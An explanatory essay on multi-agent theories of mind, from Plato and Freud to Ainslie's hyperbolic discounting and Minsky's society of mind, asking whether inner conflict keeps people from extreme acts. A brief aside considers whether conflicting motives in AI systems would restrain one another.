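# Multi-agent models of the human mind and whether inner conflict restrains people from extreme acts

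## What does it mean to say that inner conflict restrains people?

A multi-agent model of the mind explains a person's behaviour by the interaction of several partly independent motives, interests or subsystems, whereas everyday talk usually assumes a single decision-maker. Theorists call these components drives, interests, agents or subpersonalities, among other names, and the word "part" covers them all. People who accept such a model often draw the reassuring conclusion that human beings seldom do extreme things because, whatever one part of a person wants, some other part objects.

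In *How is Willpower Possible?*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada (2012) describes Sally, who is on a diet and out to dinner with friends when the dessert cart arrives. At that moment she wants a slice of key lime pie more than anything else, but she also wants to keep to her diet. Sally is in inner conflict, a state in which a person's own motives favour incompatible acts. Many philosophers hold that people who believe they are free to act do whatever they most want to do. That view makes it hard to explain how Sally could use willpower, because she would eat the pie without trying to stop herself if she most wanted it, and would not need willpower if she most wanted to keep to her diet. Sripada's solution is that Sally has two motivational systems, one that deliberates and one that runs on emotion, and only the deliberating system can use willpower.

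### Plato's Leontius and Freud's garrison

People have explained inner conflict by dividing the person into parts since at least Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates considers a thirsty man who refuses to drink. Socrates argues that the same part of a person cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time, so whatever holds the man back must be different from his thirst. He names the two parts reason and appetite. He then tells the story of Leontius, who noticed corpses at a place of execution and wanted to look at them, but was disgusted by the wish. Leontius resisted for a time, until his desire overpowered him and he ran up to the bodies, cursing his own eyes. Socrates takes Leontius's anger at himself as the mark of a third part, spirit, which normally sides with reason.

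Leontius's disgust only delayed him before he gave in to his desire. Plato says a just man does not embezzle a deposit, rob a temple or betray his comrades because each part of his soul does its own work, and appetite and spirit agree that reason should rule. The well-behaved person in the *Republic* therefore has rather little inner conflict. Spirit is also an unreliable restraint, because it can drive violent acts as well as oppose shabby ones. In a noble man who believes himself wronged, it fights on until it wins or he dies, unless reason calls it back as a shepherd calls a dog.

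Sigmund Freud divided the mind differently, into the id, the ego and the super-ego. His id is a disorganised store of instinctual drives with no morality. The ego deals with the outside world and controls movement. The super-ego, which takes over the authority of the parents, judges the ego and punishes it with guilt. In *The Ego and the Id*, he compared the ego to a rider on a stronger horse, who must often guide the animal where it already wants to go. In *The Anatomy of the Mental Personality*, Freud (1933) wrote that the ego has three harsh masters, the external world, the super-ego and the id, and frequently gives way under the task of satisfying them all. He also warned against imagining sharp borders between the parts of the mind.

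Freud (1929) had made the restraint claim in almost complete form a few years earlier, in *Civilization and Its Discontents*. He argued that people have a powerful share of aggressiveness, that mental "counter-forces" normally inhibit it, and that cruelty breaks out when those forces are out of action. The most important of these forces is conscience, which he said keeps watch inside the person "like a garrison in a conquered city". As proof he cited the invasions of the Huns, the crusaders' capture of Jerusalem and the First World War. These examples are weak proof because they show that people can be cruel, but not that conscience had been restraining the same people earlier. The crusaders' circumstances had also changed by the time they were inside Jerusalem, which may explain their cruelty. They had weapons, helpless victims and approving companions, and could be fairly sure that nobody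 would punish them.

Freud thought that the super-ego directs at a person the same aggression that the person would have liked to direct at others, and that blocking outward aggression increases self-destruction. He admitted that he assumed a destructive instinct behind this aggression mainly on theoretical grounds. But if he was even partly right, an inner opponent that protects other people may endanger the person who has it.

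### Conflict in the moment and conflict over time

Sally wants to eat the pie and to keep to her diet at the same time, just as Leontius felt desire and disgust together. Other conflicts are between what a person wants now and what they will want later. Sripada calls self-control synchronic when it works against a desire the person has now, and diachronic when it works against one they expect to have later. Sally would have used diachronic self-control if she had spent the afternoon persuading her friends to choose a restaurant with no desserts.

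The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples of people who try to control what their later selves do. Schelling (1980) observed that a smoker can behave like two selves continually competing for control, one wanting clean lungs and a long life and the other adoring tobacco. Chronically late people set their watches ahead, and some people have had their jaws wired shut. Schelling had also heard of a corporate dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30 and served only what diners had ordered then. A diner's preferences before and after he gets hungry hardly compete there, because he orders sensibly at 9:30, when he is full from breakfast, and has no choice left to make by noon, when he is hungry.

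This difference in timing could determine whether a motive prevents an extreme act. A motive that is active at the moment of action can at least compete with the urge to act. One that is strong in the morning and again the next day, but inactive on the night of the act, cannot prevent it unless the person has already taken a precaution, such as giving a gun to a neighbour. Freud described remorse in similar terms. The person has a conscience before the deed, but it is "limited in its strength", and a need grows strong enough to override it. Satisfaction then weakens the need, and the old balance returns.

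### What counts as extreme, and what counts as restraint

An extreme act does grave or irreversible harm to oneself or others, or sacrifices most of a person's concerns for the sake of one. Murder and suicide are extreme acts, and so is abandoning one's children, work and safety for a cause, even if no stranger is hurt. An extreme act is not necessarily wrong. Giving up everything to hide refugees would also count. Eating a slice of pie or smoking a cigarette would not, so evidence about everyday temptations applies to extreme acts only by analogy.

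Inner conflict restrains a person when they want to do something but their own opposing motives stop them. Someone who has never wanted to kill anyone is peaceful, but not restrained in this sense. The term also excludes cases where fear of punishment by others or lack of means prevents the act.

This definition excludes fear, which is awkward because fear of prison is a motive inside the person that opposes the act. But that fear depends on other people and goes away when they stop watching. Freud noticed that many adults allow themselves any enjoyable bad thing so long as they are sure the authorities will not find out, and he refused to call their anxiety conscience. We can use his distinction as a test by asking whether the person would still hold back if nobody could ever know. Ties to other people only sometimes count as inner restraint. A man who puts a gun away because he pictures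 his daughter's grief is restrained by his own love for her, but if his brother takes the gun from him, the restraint comes from outside.

### The claim in three steps

The claim that inner conflict keeps people from extreme acts is really three claims, each resting on the one before:

1. People have plural motives.
2. Some of those motives oppose extreme acts.
3. That opposition, and not something else, explains why such acts are rare.

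Hardly anyone disputes that people have more than one motive, and psychologists can record motives in conflict. *Everyday temptations* (2012) collected 7,827 reports of desires from 205 adults who wore beepers for a week, to measure how often a desire conflicted with another goal and how often people resisted it. The claim that inner conflict restrains people requires only opposed motives, so the parts of a mind need not be small people with plans of their own. Kaj Sotala, who has written at length on multi-agent models, allows that the parts may be something more passive, such as different sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn.

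It is less obvious that some of those motives oppose extreme acts. That depends more on what the motives are about than on how many there are. A person can have twenty motives and still have no reason to care about a stranger's life. Hatred, loyalty to friends, ambition and the wish to look brave may also all motivate the same killing.

The rarity of extreme acts does not by itself show that inner conflict prevents them. In a town of 100,000 adults, the same single murder in a year could occur whether ten people or 10,000 seriously wanted to kill someone. If ten did, restraint stopped at most nine of them, and the other 99,990 adults simply had no serious desire to kill. If 10,000 did, restraint may have prevented thousands of murders, though some of those people will have lacked a weapon or feared prison.

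The question also comes up about AI systems, because training can leave one system with several motives, and some people hope these would restrain one another as a person's motives are supposed to. If something else, such as weak desires, limited means or the police, keeps people from extreme acts, the human case doesn't support that hope.

### Other reasons why extreme acts might be rare

At least five rival explanations predict a town where extreme acts are rare. They differ on what the people who abstain are like and on what would make such acts more common.

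| Explanation | The person who does not act | What should raise the number of acts |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Wants to act and has a strong motive of their own against it | A weaker opposing motive, with desire, means and penalties unchanged |
| No desire | Feels no pull towards the act | A new grievance, reward or cause |
| No means | Would act, but lacks the weapon, skill or opportunity | Easier access to any of these |
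| Fear of punishment | Would act if sure of getting away with it | Secrecy, or a collapse of policing |
| Social ties | Has people nearby who would notice and step in | Isolation, or a move into a group that approves |
| Habit | Follows a routine in which the act never comes up | A break in the routine, such as war or migration |

Two of the rivals, lack of desire and habit, have some support from research on milder temptations. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) reviews evidence that people with high trait self-control are not necessarily better at resisting a desire once they have it, and that they report fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. In one experiment it cites, high scorers ate more unhealthy snacks than others did after a task that had already required self-control. If grave acts follow the same pattern, the people least likely to commit them will be those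 with the least to restrain, much like Plato's just man. Whether they do is an open question, since eating a snack and killing someone differ in almost every respect that might matter.

These rival explanations can also be connected in one person's history. Someone who has restrained his temper a thousand times may end up calm by habit, with no conflict left to report, and that habit would have come from restraint. Freud gave a similar account of fear, in which a child first gives up a satisfaction because he fears his parents, then internalizes their authority, so that his fear of punishment continues as conscience. A survey of adults at one point in time would miss both histories.

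The most informative evidence comes from people who have the desire and the means and who expect no penalty, because they differ only in the strength of the opposing motive. If inner conflict restrains people, few of them should act when that motive is strong, and more should act as it weakens. People who lack the motive altogether provide the hardest test. If people who feel no reluctance to hurt others mostly live peacefully anyway, something other than inner conflict is keeping them peaceful, and it could well be keeping everyone else peaceful too.

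Some people have a strong motive against an act, show every sign of it, and go ahead anyway. Leontius is a mild example. Such cases show that a real motive against an act can be too weak to prevent it. They refute the view that a single inner objection blocks an act, but not the more modest view that objections make the act less likely. Which view is right depends on the arbitration rule, which is how opposed motives turn into one act, since an objection that works as a veto restrains people far more than one that is only weighed against other motives.

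All of this is hard to observe because successful restraint leaves no event to record. The only way to count murders that people considered but decided against is to ask, and the people asked have good reason to mention their conscience before their lack of nerve. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by holding the means and the penalties fixed, but they can only study much milder acts.

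## How does picoeconomics explain conflict between present and future selves?

Picoeconomics is a theory of how a person's motives compete over time. Its founder, the American psychiatrist George Ainslie, calls the competing parts interests. Two interests may share some goals, such as staying sober in the long run, but differ over others, such as getting drunk tonight. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argued that all interests compete in one marketplace, and that the person chooses whichever option promises the most reward at that moment, after discounting for delay. In this view, no interest has a veto, and no separate faculty of reason can overrule the choice. A tempted person can hold back only if something else is worth more to her at that moment, or if she has already put the temptation out of reach.

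### Why preferences reverse

Economists have usually assumed that people discount exponentially, so that a reward loses the same proportion of its remaining value for every extra day of waiting. Someone who discounts this way never changes her mind merely because time has passed. The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1956 that any other curve leads to changes of mind, and in 1975 Ainslie proposed that the true curve is a hyperbola, in which value is roughly inversely proportional to delay. The usual formula, which comes from the psychologist James Mazur, is

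V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience.

Suppose that k is 1 per day, so a reward a day away is worth half as much as one available now. A woman must choose between 60 now and 100 tomorrow. The 60 is worth 60 to her and the 100 is worth 50, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the 60 was worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the 100 was worth 100/12, or about 8.3, so she intended to wait. Her preference flips half a day before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 40, even though she has learned nothing new about either reward.

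An exponential discounter who halves a reward's value for each day of delay would also take the 60, as she had planned. Ten days earlier, she would have divided both values by 1,024, so the smaller reward would still have been worth 1.2 times as much to her as the larger one.

Experimenters have found reversals like this in people and in animals. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso cite a 1995 study by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein in which more than 90 per cent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash award to a larger, later one as the delay to both grew. In another experiment they cite, most participants preferred a short, immediate break from an irritating noise to a longer, later one, but preferred the longer break when both were further off. Pigeons choosing between portions of food reverse their preferences in the same way.

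If people and animals foresee that their preferences will reverse, they should sometimes act in advance to prevent it. Ainslie reported in 1974 that some pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to remove a later choice between a little food immediately and more food after a delay. In a 1983 experiment, animals pressed a lever that committed them to a small, early electric shock. Otherwise they would have had to choose between that shock and a larger, later one just before the small one was due, when putting it off would be most tempting.

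Experimenters find it hard to strain people's self-control in a laboratory, so most of the evidence that people commit themselves in advance comes from surveys of what they buy and from their own reports. Some shoppers buy tempting food in small packets although large ones are cheaper, and some students arrange early deadlines for their term papers. Not every such case involves self-control. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts at higher prices, but a household might buy coal that way simply because it is short of cash.

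### Why a series of choices can be easier than one

Hyperbolic discounting readily explains temptation, but it is less clear how anyone who discounts this way could resist it. Ainslie argues that people can resist when they judge several choices together.

Suppose the woman faces the choice between 60 and 100 four times, three days apart, and must decide now for all four. The four smaller rewards are worth 60, 15, 8.6 and 6 to her now, a total of 89.6. The four larger ones, each a day later, are worth 50, 20, 12.5 and 9.1, a total of 91.6, so she now prefers to wait. With only three choices, she would still prefer the smaller rewards, by 83.6 to 82.5. The smaller reward has the advantage only when it is immediate, which is true only in the first choice. For an exponential discounter, the smaller rewards would keep their lead of 1.2 to 1 however long the series was.

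Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this with students in 2001. They first used an auction procedure to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one. Some students then chose separately each week for five weeks, while others chose for all five weeks at once. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (Ainslie, 2006) reports that those who chose all at once took the larger sums substantially more often, and that the effect was even greater when the reward was pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats, which waited for the larger amount of sugar water more often when one choice determined the next three trials.

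These results support the arithmetic, and the rat results make it unlikely that the students were only trying to look sensible to the experimenters. But choosing a forced bundle is different from exercising willpower. Students who chose for five weeks could not change their choice in the third week, while a smoker who quits has to refuse each cigarette separately and can always tell herself that she will smoke this one and stop tomorrow.

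### Bargaining with later selves

The table gives the value of that proposal in the same example. Each figure is the value the woman places on a whole pattern of choices when she makes the first one.

| | She waits on the three later occasions | She takes the 60 on the three later occasions |
|---|---|---|
| She waits today | 91.6 | 79.6 |
| She takes the 60 today | 101.6 | 89.6 |

She gains 10 by giving in today, whatever she does later. But if she reasons this way every time, she ends up with 89.6, less than the 91.6 she would get by consistently waiting. Her selves at different times are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

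In a repeated dilemma between two people, each can punish the other for defecting, but a later self can't punish an earlier one. Ainslie argues that self-prediction deters defection instead. If the woman sees herself give in today, she has less reason to expect that she will wait next time, and so will have less to lose by giving in again. This gives her a reason to treat today's choice as a test case for the whole series. A policy of treating choices this way is a personal rule. Ainslie compares it to a self-enforcing contract between traders who have no court to appeal to but deal honestly because continued trust is worth more to them than cheating once.

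The strength of such a rule depends on what she believes about herself. The three later occasions are worth 12 more to her today if she waits on all of them than if she waits on none. Giving in today gains her 10. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if she thinks that giving in would lower her chance of waiting later by more than about 83 percentage points, which is a large effect for one lapse. If the series had ten choices, the difference would be 22.9, and a drop of about 44 points would be enough. Small changes in how she sees today's choice can therefore change what she does, even if the rewards stay the same. For this reason, Ainslie denies that anyone could predict a person's choices from her incentives alone.

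Ainslie demonstrated the dilemma at a conference in 2003 by asking the audience to imagine a game show. Each person in turn could defect and receive a euro, or cooperate, in which case everyone in the room, including the cooperator, would receive ten cents. Someone who cooperated gave up 90 cents, and could gain only if her example led at least ten later players to cooperate instead of defecting. No player had a second turn, so nobody had a reason to punish anyone. Each player had to guess what the choices so far would lead the others to do.

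Ainslie and Monterosso devised a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse only while whether she will keep smoking is undecided, and Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters to her as a precedent.

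The experimental evidence for this part of the theory is more limited. Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who chose week by week, that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students waited more often than those who heard no such suggestion, but less often than those who chose for all five weeks at once. In 2010, Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues gave a similar suggestion to students choosing between money in one day and more money in ten days. It made the smokers more patient but not the non-smokers, who may have been using such methods already. Both results fit the theory, but telling students that a choice reveals what they are like may also hint at which choice the experimenter would admire. Ainslie says that direct evidence is hard to obtain and that the best argument for his account may be that it is simpler than the alternatives.

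### What willpower costs

People who rely on personal rules have an incentive to find exceptions. An alcoholic who decides that New Year's Eve doesn't count can drink tonight and still expect to stay sober for the rest of the year, but then her birthday may not count either. Ainslie thinks clear boundaries explain why some rules last better than others. The line between some drinking and none is easy to see, whereas a dieter has to eat something and can always change the limit. He cites findings that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, while 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Those figures support him only loosely, because the body may also resist weight loss more strongly than it resists giving up nicotine.

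A lapse does harm beyond the direct effects of the drink or cigarette because it weakens the person's expectation of abstaining in future. A recovering alcoholic stays sober partly because she expects to remain so, and one drink weakens that expectation just when she needs it. In a computerised prisoner's dilemma with false feedback about the partner's moves, Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues found that defections reduced cooperation more, and for longer, than cooperative moves increased it. The players thought they were responding to another person, so the result is only an analogy for how someone responds to breaking their own diet.

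After repeated lapses, people often protect a rule by narrowing it. Someone may decide that she has to smoke after meals and stop trying to resist then, so that she can still trust her resolve at other times. She then experiences her choice to smoke as a symptom she can't control. Others avoid noticing their lapses, since a lapse they don't notice leaves the rule intact.

Willpower serves a person's long-term interests only up to a point, because the rule she follows to resist temptation can become more important to her than whatever it was supposed to protect. She can't be sure how she will later judge a borderline case, so she keeps further away from temptation than the harm alone would require. After a while, merely coming near it may seem to her like a lapse. Ainslie connects this pattern with compulsive symptoms, which at their most extreme amount to obsessive-compulsive personality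 disorder, and suggests that rules about one kind of choice may produce anorexia or miserliness.

Researchers disagree about how much effort self-control takes. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2020) distinguished suppression, in which a person struggles against an impulse, from resolve, in which the person relies on a rule. He had earlier pointed to Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and report that abstaining takes them little effort. In *Resolve is always effortful*, Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept the distinction but argue that such people are no longer using resolve and instead have a habit that earlier resolve produced.

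### Rival explanations of self-control

In the 1990s, the economist David Laibson proposed a simpler curve, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which most behavioural economists have adopted. It multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by a fixed fraction, β, and then discounts it exponentially at a rate set by δ. A delayed reward is therefore worth V = A × β × δ^D, and an immediate one is worth V = A. If β is 0.5 and δ is practically 1, the woman again values 60 now at 60 and 100 tomorrow at 50. A day earlier, the two are worth 30 and 50, so her preference still reverses. Economists like this formula because it keeps most of the mathematics of consistent choice and attributes the inconsistency only to the extra weight people give immediate rewards.

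One explanation for the special pull of the present is what the economist George Loewenstein calls visceral motives, such as hunger or craving. Ainslie objects that people also procrastinate over dull tasks, and that they buy houses against their better judgment, which takes longer than any state of arousal could last. He adds that preferences sometimes reverse even when neither reward is immediate. People who prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three often don't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six.

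His other objection concerns bundling. Suppose someone expects a reward of 10 units every ten days, starting ten days from now, and the first is worth 1 unit to her today. If she discounts exponentially, the first four rewards are together worth 1.11 units today, and the first ten are worth hardly more. If she discounts hyperbolically, the first four are worth 2.15 units and the first ten are worth 3.08. Distant rewards therefore give a hyperbolic discounter much more reason to keep a rule.

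This argument works only against a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who also discounts the distant future steeply. With β at 0.5 and δ near 1, bundling two choices would be enough, because the larger rewards would have a combined value of 100, compared with 90 for the smaller ones. Ainslie accepts that people with such shallow long-run discounting could benefit from bundling. He replies that they must have acquired it, because infants discount steeply and adults still do when they want relief from boredom or noise. He therefore argues that a theory of self-control shouldn't start by assuming shallow discounting, which he considers one of the results of self-control.

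In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a different model, in which a farsighted planner sets policies for a series of shortsighted doers. This fits the way people talk about themselves, and early brain scans appeared to support such a division, but later scans contradicted them. Ainslie asks how the planner controls the doers. If it has a special supply of willpower, the source of that willpower needs explaining, as does why it works better against smoking than against overeating. In a later version by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, the long-run self chooses what its short-run selves will value, but Ainslie finds it unclear what stops a short-run self from taking that power for its own purposes. In his own theory, the same woman is both planner and doer, and her role depends on whether she sees the drink in front of her as one drink or as a test of her sobriety.

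In 2004, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed a model closer to Ainslie's. As Ainslie describes it, people keep personal rules because their actions are evidence of what they will do later, and they need this evidence because they remember their past motives imperfectly. A man who can't recall how strong his craving was last month can at least recall whether he drank. Ainslie considers the assumption of imperfect memory unnecessary, since hyperbolic discounters would have reason to watch their own behaviour even if they remembered perfectly. In both models, a person can hold back today to preserve confidence in what she will do tomorrow, which is the point that matters most for restraint.

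More recently, *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) challenged the curve itself, arguing that much of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Enke and colleagues gave 500 people 18 choices about delayed payments, and the same 18 choices in a form that involved no delay. For example, instead of valuing $50 in twelve months, a participant would value $50 that the experimenters would shrink by 4 per cent twelve times and then pay immediately. That payment is worth $30.64, so any other answer is a mistake. Participants undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, the same pattern that hyperbolic discounting produces.

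When the researchers fitted Laibson's formula to these answers, they got a β of 0.85, which economists would normally take as strong evidence of bias towards the present, although every payment was immediate. People's behaviour in the two versions correlated at 0.34. In a separate group of 645 people, those who felt sure of their choices discounted almost exponentially. Another 302 people's choices became more hyperbolic when the researchers described payments or delays as algebraic expressions. A related paper, Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, uses people's doubts about their own decisions to explain why discounting often looks hyperbolic even when the present is not involved. Such doubts may account for some of the evidence that Ainslie brings against the visceral explanation.

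The challenge affects the two halves of his theory differently. Enke and colleagues find that complexity doesn't distort estimates of present bias when experimenters delay both payments by the same amount. Kirby and Herrnstein's experiment varied delays in that way, so the challenge weakens the evidence that preferences reverse less than it weakens the evidence for the exact curve. Bundling, however, depends on how much people value distant rewards, and Enke and colleagues think people overvalue distant money because they don't adjust enough for long delays.

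Ainslie had earlier stressed the animal experiments because people often report what they think is rational, and he said he was surprised that people discount money hyperbolically at all. Difficulty with compound interest is unlikely to explain hyperbolic discounting in pigeons. But an animal might still misjudge a long interval, and Ainslie likens the hyperbola to the way organisms perceive changes in brightness or warmth in proportion to the previous level. The difference between a preference and a misperception may therefore be smaller in animals than in people answering a questionnaire about money.

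### Personal rules and extreme acts

Ainslie's usual examples are cigarettes, drink and desserts, but his theory also suggests how a person might restrain herself from something much worse. A rule against killing has an exceptionally clear boundary. Ainslie thinks people experience their strongest commitments as traits of character, such as not being the kind of person who cheats a friend. He compares such rules to governments' reluctance to use even one nuclear weapon in case nuclear war becomes general. A rule like this is an inner restraint because it doesn't depend on anyone else finding out. The person would know she had broken it, unless she persuaded herself that this case was different.

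The comparison with smoking fails, however, if the angel tells a man who wants to kill his business partner that he will never be violent again, whatever he does tonight. Unlike the smoker, who lost her reason to refuse the cigarette, this man still has almost every reason he had before, because one killing does its full harm by itself. If he holds back out of concern for his partner, that concern explains his restraint without any appeal to precedent. Personal rules are likely to matter more to a man who comes close to hitting his wife every week, since he faces a series of similar choices and may see each one as a sign of what he will do next. On Ainslie's logic, hitting her once would also weaken his restraint against doing it again.

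An irreversible act is also harder to guard against than a bad habit. The woman in the worked example prefers the smaller reward for only half a day at a time, and if she gives in she can try again three days later, but someone who kills during an equally short interval can't undo it. Giving a gun to a neighbour beforehand would help, but the theory doesn't imply that a person's other interests will win at the critical moment.

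Rules can also drive people towards extreme acts. If Ainslie is right about anorexia, a person may begin with a rule that protects her from overeating and end by starving, because each meal now threatens everything she has staked on the rule. She still feels inner conflict because she is hungry, but under her rule hunger is a temptation she has to resist. Someone who has sworn to fast to death for a cause, or to avenge a brother, could be in a similar position, because each day they persist gives them more to lose by turning back.

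Ainslie also argues against dividing the self into planners and doers. A person who values good relations with others may have to control an urge to take revenge on a rival, but a person bent on revenge also needs self-control to avoid striking too early or panicking halfway through. The same techniques that keep one person from attacking a rival can help another wait for the right time to attack.

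## What are the parts in Minsky's society of mind, and does the brain contain them?

Ainslie's interests are fairly sophisticated, since an interest in staying sober includes a forecast of how the person will behave next month. Marvin Minsky, an American computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, wanted to explain the mind using parts that have no intelligence of their own. He thought that a theory that puts clever little people inside the head still has to explain how those people think. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book of 270 short essays, he called the simplest parts agents. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) compares an agent to a subroutine in a computer program. An agency is a group of agents that together do something none of them could do alone.

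The theory grew out of a robot project in the late 1960s. Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students connected a mechanical hand to a television camera and tried to make it copy structures made of children's blocks. No single method worked well. The robot could rarely identify an object's shape by vision alone, so it needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to encounter and programs that checked by touch whether a block was where it seemed to be. The finished machine used hundreds of small programs. The project is evidence about what stacking blocks requires, but not about how brains work, and Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory.

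Minsky's main example is a child building a tower. An agency called Builder switches on three agents, Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, and Get depends on other agents that move the hand and grasp a block. Builder contains only switches, though to anyone watching from outside it would seem to know how to make towers. Minsky writes about what an agent wants as shorthand for the conditions that switch it on and off.

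### Builder, Wrecker and the principle of noncompromise

In the essay *Conflict*, Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Wrecker at first depends on Builder to make a tower. They come into conflict once the tower is tall enough to trigger Wrecker while Builder is still adding blocks. Both belong to a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals inside a still higher one, Play. Play in turn competes with agents such as Eat and Sleep. Minsky assumes that a long conflict between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play-with-Blocks against its rivals, and then weakens Play, until Eat or Sleep takes over.

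Minsky's principle of noncompromise says that the longer a conflict lasts among the agents below an agency, the weaker that agency becomes against its own competitors. He thought low-level agents were too simple to negotiate, but that larger agencies might. For example, Wrecker might agree to wait for one more block because the crash will be louder.

In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) applies the same idea to how children judge amounts. Young children often think a tall, thin jar holds more water than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the water from one into the other. Minsky imagines an agent that reports "more" when something looks taller, "less" when it looks thinner, and nothing when it looks both. The conflicting signals produce no answer, so another agency can settle the matter, perhaps one that remembers that nobody added any water.

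The conflict helps the child with the jars, but it would not always make a person's behaviour safer. If Minsky is right, two opposed motives soon weaken the agency they belong to and let a third motive take control, which may be milder or worse than either of them. A man who can't decide whether to confront his brother or forgive him may give up and go to bed, or he may start drinking and then drive to his brother's house.

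Minsky also describes a child who is called away from his blocks and knocks the tower down with a sudden kick. Play had been holding Wrecker back. Once Play loses control, Wrecker needs to stay active only long enough for one kick to destroy a tower that may have taken half an hour to build. Ainslie's theory has a similar problem with irreversible acts. In Minsky's example, the struggle for control also frees the destructive motive.

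Larger parts can take turns in the same way. In *The Self*, a draft chapter of a later book, Minsky (2005) imagines a woman called Joan who might choose the most profitable option when her "Business Self" is active and the one that best fits her ideals when her "Ethical Self" is. Her ideals can't affect a choice she makes while another part is active, unless that part shares them.

Minsky believed that minds need checks and balances. He recalled trying to work on a problem when he was bored and sleepy, and keeping himself awake by imagining that a rival, whom he called Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. The rival in fact had no interest in that sort of problem. Minsky thought he needed this trick because direct control would be too dangerous. If the agency for work could switch off sleep, people would wear out their bodies, and a species that could switch off hunger or pain would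 soon die out. He thought nobody would get through a day if one agency could take control of all the others and keep it.

This comes close to the claim that inner conflict restrains people from extreme acts, but the dangers Minsky mentions are mostly to the person's own body, not to other people. The story also shows how easily one motive can overcome a check by arousing another. Minsky overcame his sleepiness by making himself angry about something that wasn't happening, and someone hesitating over revenge could overcome their hesitation the same way.

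### Suppressors and censors

Two kinds of agent in the theory, suppressors and censors, exist to prevent actions or ideas. In *Suppressors*, a suppressor recognises a state of mind that led to a mistake in the past, blocks the action, and makes the person wait until they think of an alternative. A censor acts earlier, at one of the states that usually come before the bad idea, so that the idea never occurs. In *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, from the same later book, a suppressor can veto an action that a person is considering, whereas a censor keeps them from ever thinking of putting a finger in a flame.

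Minsky took the idea from Freud, who thought that mental censors keep forbidden wishes out of consciousness and that jokes slip past them in disguise. In *JOKES and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, Minsky (1980) extended the idea to faulty reasoning and sketched how a censor might learn. In his sketch, one part of the brain deals with the outside world, and a second part observes and influences only the first. The second part needs a short-term memory of what the first was doing just before something went wrong, and a long-term memory to store that pattern. It doesn't have to understand what the first part's thoughts are about.

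Censors save time because they redirect thought instead of stopping it, but they need a lot of memory. If each state of mind can follow from ten others, a censor that acts one step early has to recognise ten states, and one that acts three steps early has to recognise a thousand. According to *Censors*, this exponential growth is why a mind can't avoid every mistake by acting early enough, so solving a complex problem also takes a positive plan.

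Censors can also interfere with planning. Minsky points out that people sketching a long-range plan have to set minor obstacles aside, and that too many active censors would make them abandon any strategy that wasn't certain to work. So the mind must sometimes suppress its censors. He was thinking of ordinary projects, but plotting a murder is also long-range planning. If planning does suppress censors, a murder that takes months to prepare may face less inner opposition than the long preparation suggests.

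Restraint is harder to distinguish from lack of desire when it comes from a censor rather than a suppressor. Someone whose suppressor stops him from hitting a colleague knows that he wanted to do it. If an effective censor had acted instead, he would feel no such desire and would tell a researcher that the thought had never crossed his mind, as would a person with no violent desires. Minsky suspected that censors make up a large part of the mind, and that psychologists overlook them because it is easier to study what people do than what they don't do.

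That may be true, but it makes censors hard to test, because any act that never happens could be credited to one. Minsky offered some indirect evidence from jokes, which are less funny the second time. He thought this was because the first hearing creates a new censor or extends an old one. But people also tire of familiar songs and stories, even when no forbidden thought is involved. His censors also learn from mistakes, so it is unclear how they would come to block an act the person has never committed, such as murder. They would have to learn from lesser acts, imagination or other people's prohibitions, and Minsky does compare them to a community's taboos.

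### Why would evolution produce a divided mind?

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system may contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Natural selection therefore might not remove inner conflict, despite the time an animal loses when it is torn between fleeing and feeding.

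A simple illustration, separate from the proof, makes the result less surprising. Suppose an animal in a burrow can detect ten levels of hunger and ten levels of danger. A brain that stored the best action for every combination would need 100 entries, or 100,000 if there were five such needs. A simpler brain could have one part that pushes the animal out more strongly as it gets hungrier and another that pushes it back in more strongly as danger rises, with the stronger push winning. Five such parts would need only 50 settings in total. The animal would be eaten if it had only the feeding part and would starve if it had only the fearful part, but the two together keep it alive.

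Livnat and Pippenger therefore answer the objection that evolution would never tolerate inner conflict. They show that an optimal brain can have conflicting parts, but other evidence is needed to show that human brains are built that way. Their result also gives no reason to expect moderate behaviour. The parts serve the whole system's purpose, so if attacking a rival sometimes serves that purpose, a well-designed set of conflicting parts will attack.

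*Selection processes for subagents*, a forum post about brains and AI systems, suggests that selection for circuits that finish in few steps would also favour separate modules running in parallel.

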